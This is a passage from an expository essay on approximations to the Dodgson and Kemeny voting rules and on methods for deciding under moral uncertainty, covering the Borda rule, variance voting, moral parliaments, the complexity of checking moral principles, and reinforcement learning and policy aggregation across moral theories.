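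Checking all the earlier profiles takes exponential time, so Caragiannis and colleagues also give a polynomial-time rule. It uses linear programs to bound how high each rival's score could have been before the winner moved up. The rule is monotonic and has an approximation ratio of 2H.

The exact rule's winner can also change when every voter is replaced by the same number of copies. Any rule that prevents this has a much weaker approximation ratio, which grows at least in proportion to m log m even with unlimited computing time. Nicolaus Tideman's simplified Dodgson rule prevents it and is also fast and monotonic. It adds up the margins of an option's defeats and elects the option with the lowest total. In the Hiring Decision, C loses by 2, and A and B lose by 4 each, so C wins. The proven ratio is m(log₂ m + 3), or about 146 for 20 options. A guarantee this weak reveals little about any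 particular election, but Tideman's rule is still better behaved than Dodgson's. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (2010) proposes maximin, an even simpler rule with a similar trade-off, which elects the option whose worst defeat is the narrowest.

These rules keep other faults of Dodgson's rule, such as sometimes electing an option that loses to every other option. In Brandt's example with 29 voters, D loses to each of its three rivals by one vote, a total of 3, while the totals for C, A and B are 7, 9 and 13. Tideman's rule therefore elects D, and so does maximin. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that any approximation that never elects such an option has a ratio that grows at least in proportion to the number of voters. They prove the same for any approximation whose result cannot be affected by near-copies of an option. With thousands of voters, either kind of rule has little in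 common with Dodgson's. The faults come from measuring closeness in swaps, so more computing power would not remove them.

*Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* (2010) argues that two relaxed versions of Dodgson's rule are better than the original. Both are better at splitting ties, and one gives the same result when the whole electorate is copied. The paper also argues that the computation needed to find the exact Dodgson winner is hard to justify, because the relaxed versions would almost certainly pick the same winner.

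Approximating Kemeny's rule loses more, because the exact rule has better properties. Young and Levenglick's theorem implies that if an approximation treats the options alike and does not always return the Kemeny rankings, then either it can return the same ranking for two groups separately but not for their combined votes, or it sometimes places an option directly above one that a majority prefers to it. An authority that chose Kemeny's rule because of this theorem can't use the theorem to defend a ranking that is only close to a Kemeny ranking.

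Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022), in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, consider Kemeny approximations "typically not attractive beyond their approximation guarantee" and say many would be hard to explain to the public. They instead study simpler procedures, such as repeatedly removing the option with the lowest Borda score and placing it in the lowest open position of the ranking. Anyone can follow these eliminations and check the result by hand. The procedure is consistent and always ranks a Condorcet winner first, but by Young and Levenglick's theorem it must sometimes place an option directly above one that a majority prefers to it.

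## Does deciding between moral theories require a hard rule?

None of the best-known proposals for acting under moral uncertainty uses the Kemeny, Dodgson or Young rule. The main objection to these rules in this literature concerns how their results respond to changes in an agent's credences, and it does not depend on the rules being hard to compute.

### When averaging is impossible

MacAskill and colleagues treat voting as a fallback. By default, they recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means choosing the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across the theories. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Averaging requires amounts on a common scale, and theories can fail to provide these in two ways.

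Some moral theories only rank the options. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help somebody in need, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask which gap is larger. In *Impartial Ordinalism*, Nehring (2023) lists moral uncertainty as a possible application of methods for combining rankings, because moral theories may be "intrinsically ordinal".

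Other theories measure how much better one option is than another, but they don't share a unit. Prioritarianism, for example, resembles utilitarianism but gives extra weight to people who are worse off. Suppose a drug would give a 16-year-old nine more good years of life. A utilitarian counts this as a gain of 9. A prioritarian who takes the square root of each person's lifetime total counts it as √25 − √16 = 1, which suggests an exchange rate of nine to one. But if the patient is 64, the prioritarian gain is only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and the rate is nearly 17 to one. Neither theory determines which rate is right.

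Voting works in both situations, but if the theories do supply amounts, it throws that information away.

### The case for the Borda rule

In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a judge named Julia is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits. She can convict (A), call for a retrial (B) or acquit (C). She has 35% credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks these A, B, C; 34% in common-sense morality, which ranks them B, C, A; and 31% in a deontological theory that ranks them C, B, A. If she follows the most probable theory, she convicts an innocent man. But the retrial ranks first or second on every theory, and it wins under the Borda rule with a score of 0.68, against −0.08 for acquitting and −0.60 for convicting.

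The retrial is also the Condorcet winner, so this case does not favour the Borda rule over Kemeny's. MacAskill and colleagues choose between the rules using a condition they call Updating Consistency. Suppose a theory ranks x above y, and x also ranks above y overall. Raising the credence in that theory and lowering the others in proportion must not then put y above x. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill calls this the key reason for preferring the Borda rule.

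The Borda rule meets the condition because raising the credence in a theory moves every option's total towards its score on that theory. If x is ahead of y both in total and on that theory, x stays ahead in any weighted average of the two scores.

Condorcet extensions can fail, as in MacAskill and colleagues' example of a commander who has to take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital to distract the enemy (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), advance lightly armed (C), or advance heavily armed and kill all the enemy soldiers (D). The table simplifies their example to four moral views and changes the credences.

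| Moral view | Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise all deaths | A, B, C, D | 30% | 25% |
| Minimise deaths, ignoring enemy soldiers | D, A, B, C | 36% | 30% |
| Never kill civilians as a means | B, C, D, A | 24% | 20% |
| Never kill civilians or engineers as a means | C, D, B, A | 10% | 25% |

At first the Kemeny ranking is D, A, B, C, which overrides majority margins totalling 36 percentage points. The next best ranking overrides 40. Then the commander hears a good argument for the strictest view, and her credence in it rises from 10% to 25%. The Kemeny ranking is now B, C, D, A, which overrides 30 points, while the old ranking overrides 40. She therefore bombs the factory (B) instead of advancing heavily armed (D), although the view she has just become more confident in ranks D above B. Young's rule also switches from D to B. Dodgson's rule picks B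 both times, so it passes this test.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet extension sometimes gives a voter a worse result for taking part, a problem known as the no-show paradox. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that no Condorcet extension is suitable for moral uncertainty.

Moulin's theorem applies only to choices among four or more options. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) report in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* that, with three options, the maximin rule, which elects the option whose worst defeat is narrowest, avoids the paradox if it breaks ties in a fixed order. With three options, the Kemeny, Dodgson and Young rules elect the same winners as maximin.

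Under maximin, greater credence in a theory that ranks x above y can make y overtake x only if there are at least four options. Suppose there is only one other option, z. If the theory ranks x above z, both of x's majority margins improve by the full amount, and y's worst margin can't improve by more. If it ranks z above x, both of y's margins worsen by the full amount, and x's worst margin can't worsen by more. Either way, y can't overtake x. With a fourth option, the theory can rank one rival above both x and y and another below both. In the commander's case, the strictest view ranks C above D and B, and A below them. Greater credence in it widens D's defeat by C and narrows B's defeat by A, so B overtakes D.

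The theorem also requires a minimum number of voters, which was 25 in Moulin's proof and which later work cut to 12. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) describes a Condorcet extension, found by computer, that avoids the paradox with up to 11 voters. This doesn't help much with moral theories, because an agent can divide her credence as finely as she likes, which is equivalent to having a very large electorate.

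Computational difficulty plays no part in the argument. MacAskill and colleagues also reject Schulze's rule and ranked pairs, which run in polynomial time, because they too violate Updating Consistency. They call both rules considerably more complex than maximin, but only to explain why they use maximin as their example.

Other rules that give points for each place in a ranking also satisfy Updating Consistency, so it does not single out the Borda rule. MacAskill and colleagues add a condition called Cancellation, which requires all the options to tie if, for every pair, equal credence favors each option. Young had shown that, among rules of this kind, only the Borda rule satisfies Cancellation. The condition can be disputed. If an agent has 50% credence in the ranking A, B, C and 50% in C, B, A, Cancellation requires a three-way tie, but B may look like the safe choice. MacAskill and colleagues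 reply that preferring B amounts to risk aversion, which they also reject as a default when theories supply numbers.

### An option that nobody should choose

Suppose someone can spend a sum of money on malaria nets (A), a friend's medical bill (B) or a party for the friend (C). She has 60% credence in a theory that ranks the options A, B, C and 40% in one that ranks them B, C, A because it puts friends first.

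| Options available | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets, bill, party | 0.4 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Nets, bill | 0.2 | −0.2 | |

Under the Borda rule, she pays the bill if the party is an option but buys the nets if the venue cancels it. Her choice changes even though she would never have chosen the party, which both theories rank below the bill. Under the Kemeny, Dodgson and Young rules, she buys the nets in both cases, because the nets beat each alternative by 60 to 40.

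A defender of the Borda rule can reply that B is the better compromise when all three options are available, because it ranks first or second on both theories, while A ranks last on one. Any Condorcet extension simply follows the 60% theory here. However, B counts as a good compromise only because the party is also an option, which the second theory ranks between B and A.

Contraction Consistency is the principle that removing losing options must not change the winner. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the Borda rule violates it and say that one could reasonably find this a compelling objection, though they are not persuaded themselves. One common argument for the principle is that violating it lets people manipulate votes, but moral theories can't lie about their rankings. Another is that an agent who violates it might accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off by her own standards.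 MacAskill and colleagues cite work by Arif Ahmed that disputes this. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) replies that a minimal form of backward induction (reasoning from the last choice to the first) rebuts Ahmed's defence.

An agent could avoid the problem by scoring each option against every conceivable option, not just the available ones. The party would then affect the scores whether or not the venue cancelled. But MacAskill and colleagues tentatively reject this version because nobody could work out where an act ranks among all conceivable acts. This objection, at least, is practical, but it concerns what people can know rather than NP-hardness.

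### Hidden scales and split options

Borda scores rise by the same amount with each place in a ranking, which needs justification when a theory only ranks options. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that the method is non-arbitrary only if hidden numerical values underlie the ranking. On that view, the Borda rule does not really accommodate theories that have no such values.

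MacAskill and colleagues see the scores as a neutral way of letting each theory influence the decision in proportion to its credence, and do not claim that they measure choiceworthiness. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) gives some support for the equal steps. It relaxes Kenneth Arrow's independence condition so that the overall order of two options can depend on how many others each voter places between them, and proves that with more than three options, the only good rules that satisfy the relaxed condition are Borda rules. This would not satisfy Tarsney, since the number of available acts ranked between two others is a poor guide to the moral difference between them.

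The number of options can also depend on how somebody describes them. In another of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, Sophie sees a runaway train heading for five people. She can do nothing (A), flick a switch so that the train kills one person instead (B), or push a large man in front of it (C). She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks the options B, C, A from best to worst. She has 30% in a simple Kantian theory that ranks A first and the other two equal, and 30% in a more sophisticated one that ranks them A, B, C. The Borda scores are 0.5 for B, 0.4 for A and −0.9 for C.

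Now suppose Sophie can flick the switch left or right, with the same effect. The two ways of flicking it still score 0.5 each, but doing nothing rises to 0.6 and wins. Doing nothing gains a point from each Kantian theory, which together have 60% of the credence, and loses a point only from utilitarianism. So whether five people die depends on whether Sophie counts flicking the switch as one option or two.

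MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size. If the three original options each have size 1/3, the two ways of flicking the switch each have size 1/6. An option's score on a theory is the total size of the options the theory ranks below it minus the total size of those it ranks above it. Flicking the switch then wins by the same margin however finely Sophie describes it, and the extra arithmetic is trivial.

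Somebody still has to choose the sizes, and Tarsney doubts that there is a natural way to do so. Gustafsson adds that the repair works when one option splits into two, but not when a genuine duplicate becomes available. The duplicate has its own size, so adding it can change the result even though it is morally equivalent to an existing option.

In 2019 Tarsney proposed using a Condorcet method instead, the McKelvey uncovered set. When there are no ties, the definition in Electowiki's *Uncovered set* means that an option belongs to the set if, for every rival, it beats either that rival or a third option that beats that rival. Checking this takes polynomial time. The method often leaves several options permissible, and in the Hiring Decision it permits all three. In the commander's case it permits A, B and D at first, and A, C and D after her credence in the strictest view rises. That view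 ranks C first and B third, so replacing B with C fits her increased credence in it.

### When new moral arguments arrive

Gustafsson's main objection applies to every method that avoids comparing amounts of value across theories, including the Borda rule and Condorcet extensions. Suppose an agent has 50% credence in each of two theories. She will soon read an argument that raises her credence in one of them to 60%, then choose between a bold act and a cautious one. The cautious act is worth 4 on both theories. The bold act is worth 5 on the theory the argument supports and 1 on the other.

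With two theories and two options, every one of these methods follows the more probable theory, so she will choose the bold act whatever she reads. But if the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument supports it, and the expected value of always being bold is

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

Always being cautious is worth 4. The calculation for the second theory is the same. Both theories therefore favour a policy of caution. She knows this in advance, yet the method leads her to be bold. The argument never compares one theory's units with the other's.

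It may seem odd that the acts available depend on which argument the agent reads, but Gustafsson constructs a more complicated case without this feature. The agent could also compare whole plans at the start and stick to the best one. The Borda rule then selects caution, but she must ignore moral evidence she acquires later, and her choice depends on options that are no longer open to her.

This objection gives no reason to prefer Kemeny's rule to Borda's, since both fail. It also applies only to theories that quantify how much better one option is than another. MacAskill and colleagues would not use the Borda rule for such theories, but the method they would use instead fails in the same way.

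### Favourite theories, equalised scales and parliaments

The simplest alternative is My Favourite Theory, which tells the agent to follow the theory in which she has the most credence. It takes two searches, one for the theory with the highest credence and one for that theory's best option. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the result depends on how one divides theories. An agent might have 90% credence in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions, and 10% in egoism. Egoism is then her favourite theory, even if all ten utilitarian versions condemn what it recommends.

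Gustafsson thinks the method can be defended against this objection, but not against the case of the bold and cautious acts. One could count two theories as the same if the agent is certain they will never disagree about a choice she faces. This makes the method well defined, but an agent who expects the ten versions to disagree someday would still have to follow egoism today.

For theories that supply amounts but share no unit, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting, which Gustafsson calls variance normalisation. It replaces each theory's value for an option, v(a), with

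z(a) = (v(a) − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean of the theory's values and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. The agent then averages these scores, weighted by credence. In an example with two equally probable theories, the first gives A, B and C the values 10, 9 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 90 and 100. The rankings are exact opposites, so the options tie under the Borda rule and all six rankings tie under Kemeny's. But B is close to the best option on both theories, and it wins under variance voting with 0.59, against −0.30 for each of the others.

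Ted Lockhart had proposed equalising the gap between each theory's best and worst options. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much power to theories that sort all options into just two groups. Suppose an agent has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion people living in agony. If the gaps are equal across all possible options, one lie is as bad on the first theory as that outcome is on the second, so she is forbidden to lie to a murderer to save her family. Equalising the standard deviation instead reduces this effect, because a theory with most of its options at the two extremes has a large standard deviation relative to its range.

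MacAskill and colleagues draw another argument against Condorcet extensions from variance voting. An agent may have credence in some theories that only rank options and others that supply amounts, and Borda scores can go through the same formula as any other numbers. Kemeny's rule doesn't score individual options, so the agent would first have to merge the theories that share a scale into one ranking and then hold a vote. Suppose she has 4/9 credence in a theory that only ranks the options, with A first, B second and C third. Two other theories share a scale. One has 2/9 credence and values A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0, and the other has 3/9 and values them at 0, 10 and 20. Merging these two gives the ranking C, B, A with 5/9 of the credence, so C wins. If she then loses all confidence in the 2/9 theory, the first theory has 4/7 of the credence and A wins, even though A was the favourite of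 the theory she abandoned.

Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, nevertheless tentatively defends combining theories in stages as the least bad approach. Theories also differ in ways this example doesn't show. Some only classify acts as permissible or impermissible, and others allow infinite values or have several dimensions of value that are hard to combine into a single ranking.

Newberry and Ord develop a different idea, which Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that the outcome will be decided by proportional chances voting, a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

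Their example is Kira, who is choosing dinner.

| Moral view | Credence | Permissible meals |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| Vertebrates' welfare counts too | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| All animals' welfare counts | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Linguine with clams, lentil curry |

My Favourite Theory selects the pork pie. Choosing the meal most likely to be permissible selects the linguine, which has a 50% chance. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegates strongly object to it. But they reach this result by imagining the negotiation and give no procedure that a computer could follow, so only the final count requires a definite amount of computation, which is tiny.

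The parliament can also produce majority cycles across separate decisions. Deciding everything together would prevent this inconsistency and let delegates concede small matters in exchange for large ones, but Newberry and Ord call the result "an intractably complex decision". They recommend using the parliament only for reasonably well-defined choices.

### How much computing do the proposals need?

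The table gives the approximate work for three theories and 20 listed options.

| Method | What the agent needs from the theories | Work |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | The favourite theory's best option | About 20 comparisons |
| Borda rule | Rankings | 60 multiplications and some additions |
| Variance voting | Amounts, but no common unit | A few hundred steps |
| Uncovered set | Rankings | Fewer than 10,000 steps |
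| Moral parliament | Preferences and bargaining behaviour | Trivial vote after unspecified bargaining |
| Kemeny's rule | Rankings | About 100 million additions |

These figures don't include the work of finding each theory's verdicts, which Stenseke argues can itself be intractable. Every proposal except Kemeny's rule and the parliament's bargaining runs in polynomial time on a list of options. So an agent can act under moral uncertainty without solving an NP-hard voting problem, unless there is a good argument that only Kemeny's rule is acceptable.

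A defender of Kemeny's rule has a partial answer to the commander's case. The Kemeny ranking as a whole never moves further from a theory when credence in that theory rises. To see why, let d(r) be the distance from a ranking r to the theory's ranking, and let C(r) be r's weighted disagreement with all the other theories. The rule minimises C(r) + w·d(r), where w is the theory's weight relative to the others. Suppose r is best at weight w and s is best at a higher weight w′. Then

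C(r) + w·d(r) ≤ C(s) + w·d(s), and

C(s) + w′·d(s) ≤ C(r) + w′·d(r).

Adding these gives (w′ − w)(d(s) − d(r)) ≤ 0, so s is at least as close to the theory as r was. In the commander's case, the Kemeny ranking at first disagrees with the strictest view on four pairs of options and afterwards on only two. The ranking as a whole improves by that view's standards, even though its top option gets worse. This is a good answer for an agent that uses the whole ranking, such as one funding projects in order until the money runs out, but a much weaker one for the commander, who acts only on the first option.

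The defender can also point to the party that changed the Borda winner. Under Kemeny's rule, cancelling the party could not have changed the order of the other options, because options at the bottom of a Kemeny ranking can be removed without reordering the rest. Kemeny's rule therefore has an advantage if the list of options is likely to change or is easy to pad with bad ones, while the Borda rule has one if credences are likely to change. Both rules are quick to compute with 20 options, so computing time gives the agent little reason to prefer either.

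## What if the options are plans or policies rather than a short list?

The Borda rule is quick to compute on a list of 20 options, but when the options are whole plans, the list soon becomes too long to use. An agent that faces ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 possible plans, and one that faces fifty has about 10¹⁵. With that many, a voting rule is usable only if the agent can find the winner without checking every plan.

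### Combinations of choices

Voting separately on each choice, the obvious shortcut, can fail badly when the choices interact. Suppose the charity from the first section may now fund any combination of malaria nets, prison reform and a night shelter, but funding all three would bankrupt it. Three equally weighted theories each favour a different pair of programmes, and all rank bankruptcy last. Each programme wins its vote by two to one, so the charity funds all three and goes bankrupt.

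Voting is much easier when the choices don't interact, so that each theory can value a plan by adding up a number for each choice. If the theories share a scale, the agent can average the numbers and settle each choice separately. If they don't, variance voting is nearly as easy. It needs the standard deviation σ of each theory's values over all the plans. If answering yes instead of no to choice k changes a plan's value by dₖ, then

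σ² = ¼ Σ dₖ²,

so fifty squares replace 10¹⁵ plans. The agent divides each theory's numbers by that theory's σ and then averages them choice by choice.

For example, suppose two equally probable theories, A and B, disagree about two yes-or-no choices. Answering yes to the first adds 1 under A and subtracts 7 under B. Answering yes to the second adds 7 under A and subtracts 1 under B. Both theories have the same σ, so the agent weights them equally. Yes then totals −6 on the first choice and +6 on the second, so the agent answers no to the first and yes to the second. Each answer is the better one under the theory that assigns the choice higher stakes. Newberry and Ord's moral parliament would have to bargain to reach this trade, but when values are additive, the agent can find it with a few sums.

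The Borda rule is harder, because it requires counting the plans that a theory ranks below a given plan. If all the values are whole numbers, subtracting the number of plans worth less than 100 from the number worth less than 101 gives the number worth exactly 100. Deciding whether any plan is worth exactly 100 is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete, so exact Borda scores are NP-hard to compute. They are easy to estimate, since comparing a plan with 10,000 random ones usually gives the share it beats to within a percentage point.

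Exact scores become easy to compute again if every theory has strict priorities, so that each choice outweighs all the less important ones together. With fifty choices, a plan then moves up 2⁴⁹ places in a theory's ranking if it gives the theory's preferred answer to the most important choice, 2⁴⁸ places for the next, and so on. The agent can add up these places choice by choice, even if the theories have different priorities.

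It can also be hard to tell whether any rival beats a given plan on every theory. Suppose one theory counts only benefits and another counts only harms. Deciding whether some rival has greater benefits and smaller harms is a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. The agent can easily find a plan that no rival beats on both theories by maximising a weighted sum of their values, but it may be unable to tell whether a plan that someone else proposes is also unbeaten.

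Some theories state conditions instead of numbers, such as "if the shelter opens, it must have a nurse". Finding the plan that satisfies the most voters is NP-hard even when each voter has only one condition of the form "this or that". If the conditions are complicated, the problem is hard even with a single theory, because finding any plan that satisfies it can mean solving 3-SAT.

Averaging scales best to a huge number of plans, but it lets a theory with extreme values dominate. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. The right room contains a collapsed person, and there is a 50% chance that the left one contains four people. The left room is worth −1 and the right −2 under utilitarianism, but −10,000 and −1,000 under a theory of absolute duties. With 99% credence in utilitarianism,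 the averages are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so averaging selects the right room even though only the theory with 1% credence favors it.

Szabo and colleagues propose choosing the option with the highest median value instead, which prevents this. But the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians, so the agent could no longer settle each choice separately. Even with three theories whose values add across choices, finding the plan with the highest median can require solving a knapsack problem.

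### The cost of each theory's verdict

Before any vote, the agent must work out each theory's verdict, which can take more computation than the vote itself. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) examine how hard it is to check whether a finished plan satisfies various moral principles. In their model, a plan is a sequence of actions that change facts about the world, and the designer gives every action and fact a moral value. The table applies the principles to a case like Sophie's, in which the agent can save five people from a runaway train by pulling a lever or by pushing a large man.

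| Principle | What makes a plan permissible | Pull the lever? | Push the man? | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in it is bad in itself | Yes | No | Linear time |
| Do no harm | Leaving out actions would not prevent any harm in the outcome | No | No | coNP-complete |
| No instrumental harm | No harm is a means to the goal | Yes | No | coNP-complete |
| Double effect | No bad actions, bad goals or harm as a means; some good goal; more good than bad overall | Yes | No | coNP-complete |
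| Utilitarianism | No reachable outcome is better | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan would prevent any harm in the outcome | No | No | PSPACE-complete |

The do-no-harm principle is hard to check because several actions can be jointly responsible for a harm. If two actions would each cause the harm alone, leaving out only one doesn't prevent it, so the agent has to consider leaving out both. A plan of fifty actions has about 10¹⁵ combinations of actions to consider leaving out.

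Lindner and colleagues prove the hardness with a reduction from 3-SAT. They construct a plan that begins with a harm already present. The plan switches on a set of variables, removes the harm if all the 3-SAT conditions hold, and finally brings the harm back. Leaving out the last action and some of the switching actions prevents the harm exactly when some setting of the variables satisfies every condition.

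PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, coNP and parallel access to NP, so deciding whether a plan is permissible under utilitarianism can be at least as hard as finding a Kemeny winner. For the proof, Lindner and colleagues take an arbitrary planning problem and add two actions. The first produces one unit of good at any time, and the second produces another unit, but only after the agent has reached the original goal. A plan consisting of only the first action is permissible exactly when the original goal is unreachable.

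A shortlist makes some principles easier to apply, but not others. A utilitarian agent choosing among 20 given plans can predict and compare their outcomes. The do-no-harm principle stays hard to check even for a single plan, because checking it can involve many combinations of the plan's own actions. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018) therefore looks at ways of generating plans that satisfy the principle.

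Deontology is computationally easy here only because someone has already labelled each action good, bad or neutral. Reynolds found no such difference in difficulty between deontology and consequentialism, so the contrast depends on how one formalises the theories. An agent that is certain of utilitarianism and never holds a vote faces the same difficulty, so aggregation does not cause it.

### Voting on one action at a time

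An agent can avoid comparing whole plans if the theories vote on its next action. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents to do this in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. The agent can move in four directions, and its path determines whether it reaches a switch, pushes a man or does nothing. Reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error, estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the expected total future value, according to theory i, of taking action a in situation s. The estimate assumes that votes by all the theories, rather than theory i alone, will determine later actions.

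Under the first method, Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes for a whole episode. At every step, it can cast some of these votes for or against each action. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. Separate neural networks learn to vote to each theory's advantage. Training aims at a Nash equilibrium, in which no theory could do better by changing only its own votes.

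Credences scale the votes rather than the budgets because scaling the budgets would give a theory more influence if it were split into several versions. Suppose a vote uses up budget equal to the square of its strength. With budgets of 0.6 and 0.4, utilitarianism could cast 0.77 votes and deontology 0.63. If deontology were split into two versions that agreed about everything, with budgets of 0.2 each, they could cast 0.89 votes together and win.

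The second method, variance voting, does not allow tactical voting. It uses the same formula as for a single choice, with the estimates Qᵢ(s, a) as each theory's values, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted score. The mean is still over only the actions available in s, but the variance σᵢ² is now an average over all the situations the agent meets. If the σᵢ are constant, this amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with a single combined reward, so the vote adds almost no computation.

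In the basic experiment, the train will hit between 1 and 10 people unless the agent diverts it towards one other person. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only the harm that the agent causes. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence wins whether the train threatens two people or ten, because each theory uses its whole voting budget on the only decision. Ecoffet and Lehman call this fault Stakes Insensitivity. It partly disappears when the agent faces two trains in a row, since a theory can then save votes for a decision that may matter more.

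Variance voting does respond to the stakes. If the choice were a single step and the theories had equal credence, the agent would divert the train whenever X exceeded about 6.2. With 70% credence in utilitarianism, the threshold would be about 3.2. The stakes matter because σᵢ is an average over many situations. With a separate σᵢ for each decision, the theory with more credence would win every two-option choice, as with the bold and cautious acts.

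A second experiment adds a compromise option, diverting the train towards two people. Pushing a man is worth −1 to utilitarianism and −4 to deontology, diverting the train is worth −2 and −1, and doing nothing is worth −X and 0. Nash voting essentially never chooses the compromise, a fault that Ecoffet and Lehman call No Compromise. When the networks trained without knowing which theory they would face, the agent sometimes did compromise, which suggests that tactical voting partly causes the fault. Variance voting often compromises. For example, with X = 5, equal credences and a single decision, diverting the train scores 0.39 and the other two options score −0.20 each.

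Variance voting has a different fault. In a third experiment, the agent can also trigger a disaster that utilitarianism values at −300 and deontology at −10. It never does so, but having the option often changes its choice from diverting the train to doing nothing. The disaster widens the spread of utilitarianism's values much more than deontology's, so utilitarianism's votes on everything else count for less. In the single-step version with equal credences, the agent would now divert the train only if X exceeded 32. The Borda rule had the same fault in the party example. Nash voting is unaffected in this experiment.

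A fourth experiment shows why the value estimates have to take later votes into account. To push the man, the agent must first lie to a guard. With standard Q-learning, each theory's values are estimated as if that theory will also control the next step. Utilitarianism therefore votes strongly for the lie but often loses the vote on pushing, so the agent lies and then doesn't push the man. This mistake almost disappears when the values are learned from the actions that the combined vote selects.

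Training with Nash voting was completely unstable when the agent faced the compromise problem twice in a row, and there may be no stable equilibrium. Ecoffet and Lehman also construct a case in which training with variance voting can never stabilise. Whichever of two actions the agent adopts, it then meets situations that change the theories' variances in favour of the other action. Randomising equally between the two would be stable, but their algorithm cannot learn this.

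These experiments are demonstrations rather than strong evidence about larger systems. Each one involved two theories and a single training run of ten million steps, which took less than a day on one processor. For the unstable cases, Ecoffet and Lehman published the plots they judged closest to the equilibrium. The networks take the credences as an input, so a designer can change the credences without retraining. That would be useful if credences should change with the context, as *Accounting for Context* (2026) argues.

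### Measuring policies by volume

A policy specifies what to do in every situation, or state, so the number of policies grows even faster than the number of plans. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) includes a test problem in which people disagree about which of five warehouses matter. Each warehouse can be normal, risky or the site of an incident, so there are 3⁵ = 243 states. An inspector can visit one warehouse or none in each state, which gives 6²⁴³ policies, or about 10¹⁸⁹.

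Alamdari and colleagues describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. Each of the inspector's policies is then a list of 243 × 6 = 1,458 numbers, and the possible lists fill a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A voter's rank for a policy is the share of the solid's volume made up of policies the voter likes less. The policy's Borda score is the sum of these shares over all voters. The voters' rewards don't need a common unit, because doubling one voter's rewards leaves that voter's ranking unchanged.

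| Rule | Policy it chooses | Difficulty, given estimates of volume |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto | One that survives after each of n voters in turn removes about 1/n of the volume | Polynomial |
| Maximum quantile | One that beats the largest possible share of policies for every voter | Polynomial |
| Plurality | One that is ideal for the most voters | NP-hard, even to approximate well |
| Approval | One that beats a share α of policies for the most voters | Easy for α up to about 37%, NP-hard above 87.5% |
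| Borda | One with the largest total of shares | Open |

The 37% figure comes from the fact that any flat cut through the centre of mass of such a solid leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 36.8%, on each side. Every voter therefore prefers the policy at the centre of mass to at least that share of all policies. A maximum-quantile policy does at least as well, so its Borda score is also at least 1/e of the highest possible. To find one, the algorithm guesses a share, uses a linear program to check whether some policy reaches it for every voter, and adjusts the guess.

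Plurality is the easiest rule to compute on a short list, but it is hard for policies because the algorithm has to find the largest group of voters who share an ideal policy. This is hard only when there are many voters. With three moral theories, there are just eight groups to try, each with one linear program. For the Borda rule, Alamdari and colleagues use integer programming on rounded values. An agent that divided each of three theories' values into 100 levels would have at most a million combinations to check.

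Polynomial-time algorithms can use random sampling to estimate volumes closely. In the warehouse experiment, Alamdari and colleagues sampled 500,000 policies and fitted a curve to each voter's values. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is zero when everybody does equally well. With five voters who each cared about a different warehouse, the index was 0.02 for both the maximum-quantile and Borda rules and 0.29 for maximising the worst-off voter's reward. Maximising the sum of rewards almost ignored one voter, and its index was 0.44.

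The experiment put the last two methods at a disadvantage by multiplying each voter's penalties by a random factor. The results are good evidence against adding up rewards whose units are arbitrary. They do not show that volumes work better than variance voting, which also removes arbitrary units but was not tested.

Volumes also depend on how the designer describes the actions. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and each of two voters wants a different action taken all the time. The maximum-quantile policy takes each action half the time. If the designer splits the second action into two equivalent versions, such as Sophie flicking the switch left or right, the policy takes the first voter's action only 29% of the time. The chosen policies can also be random, which is more suitable for scheduling repeated inspections than for making a single decision about who lives.

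The number of states also limits what can be computed. Twenty warehouses would have about 3.5 billion states, so even an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would be hard to run.

### Keeping only the undominated policies

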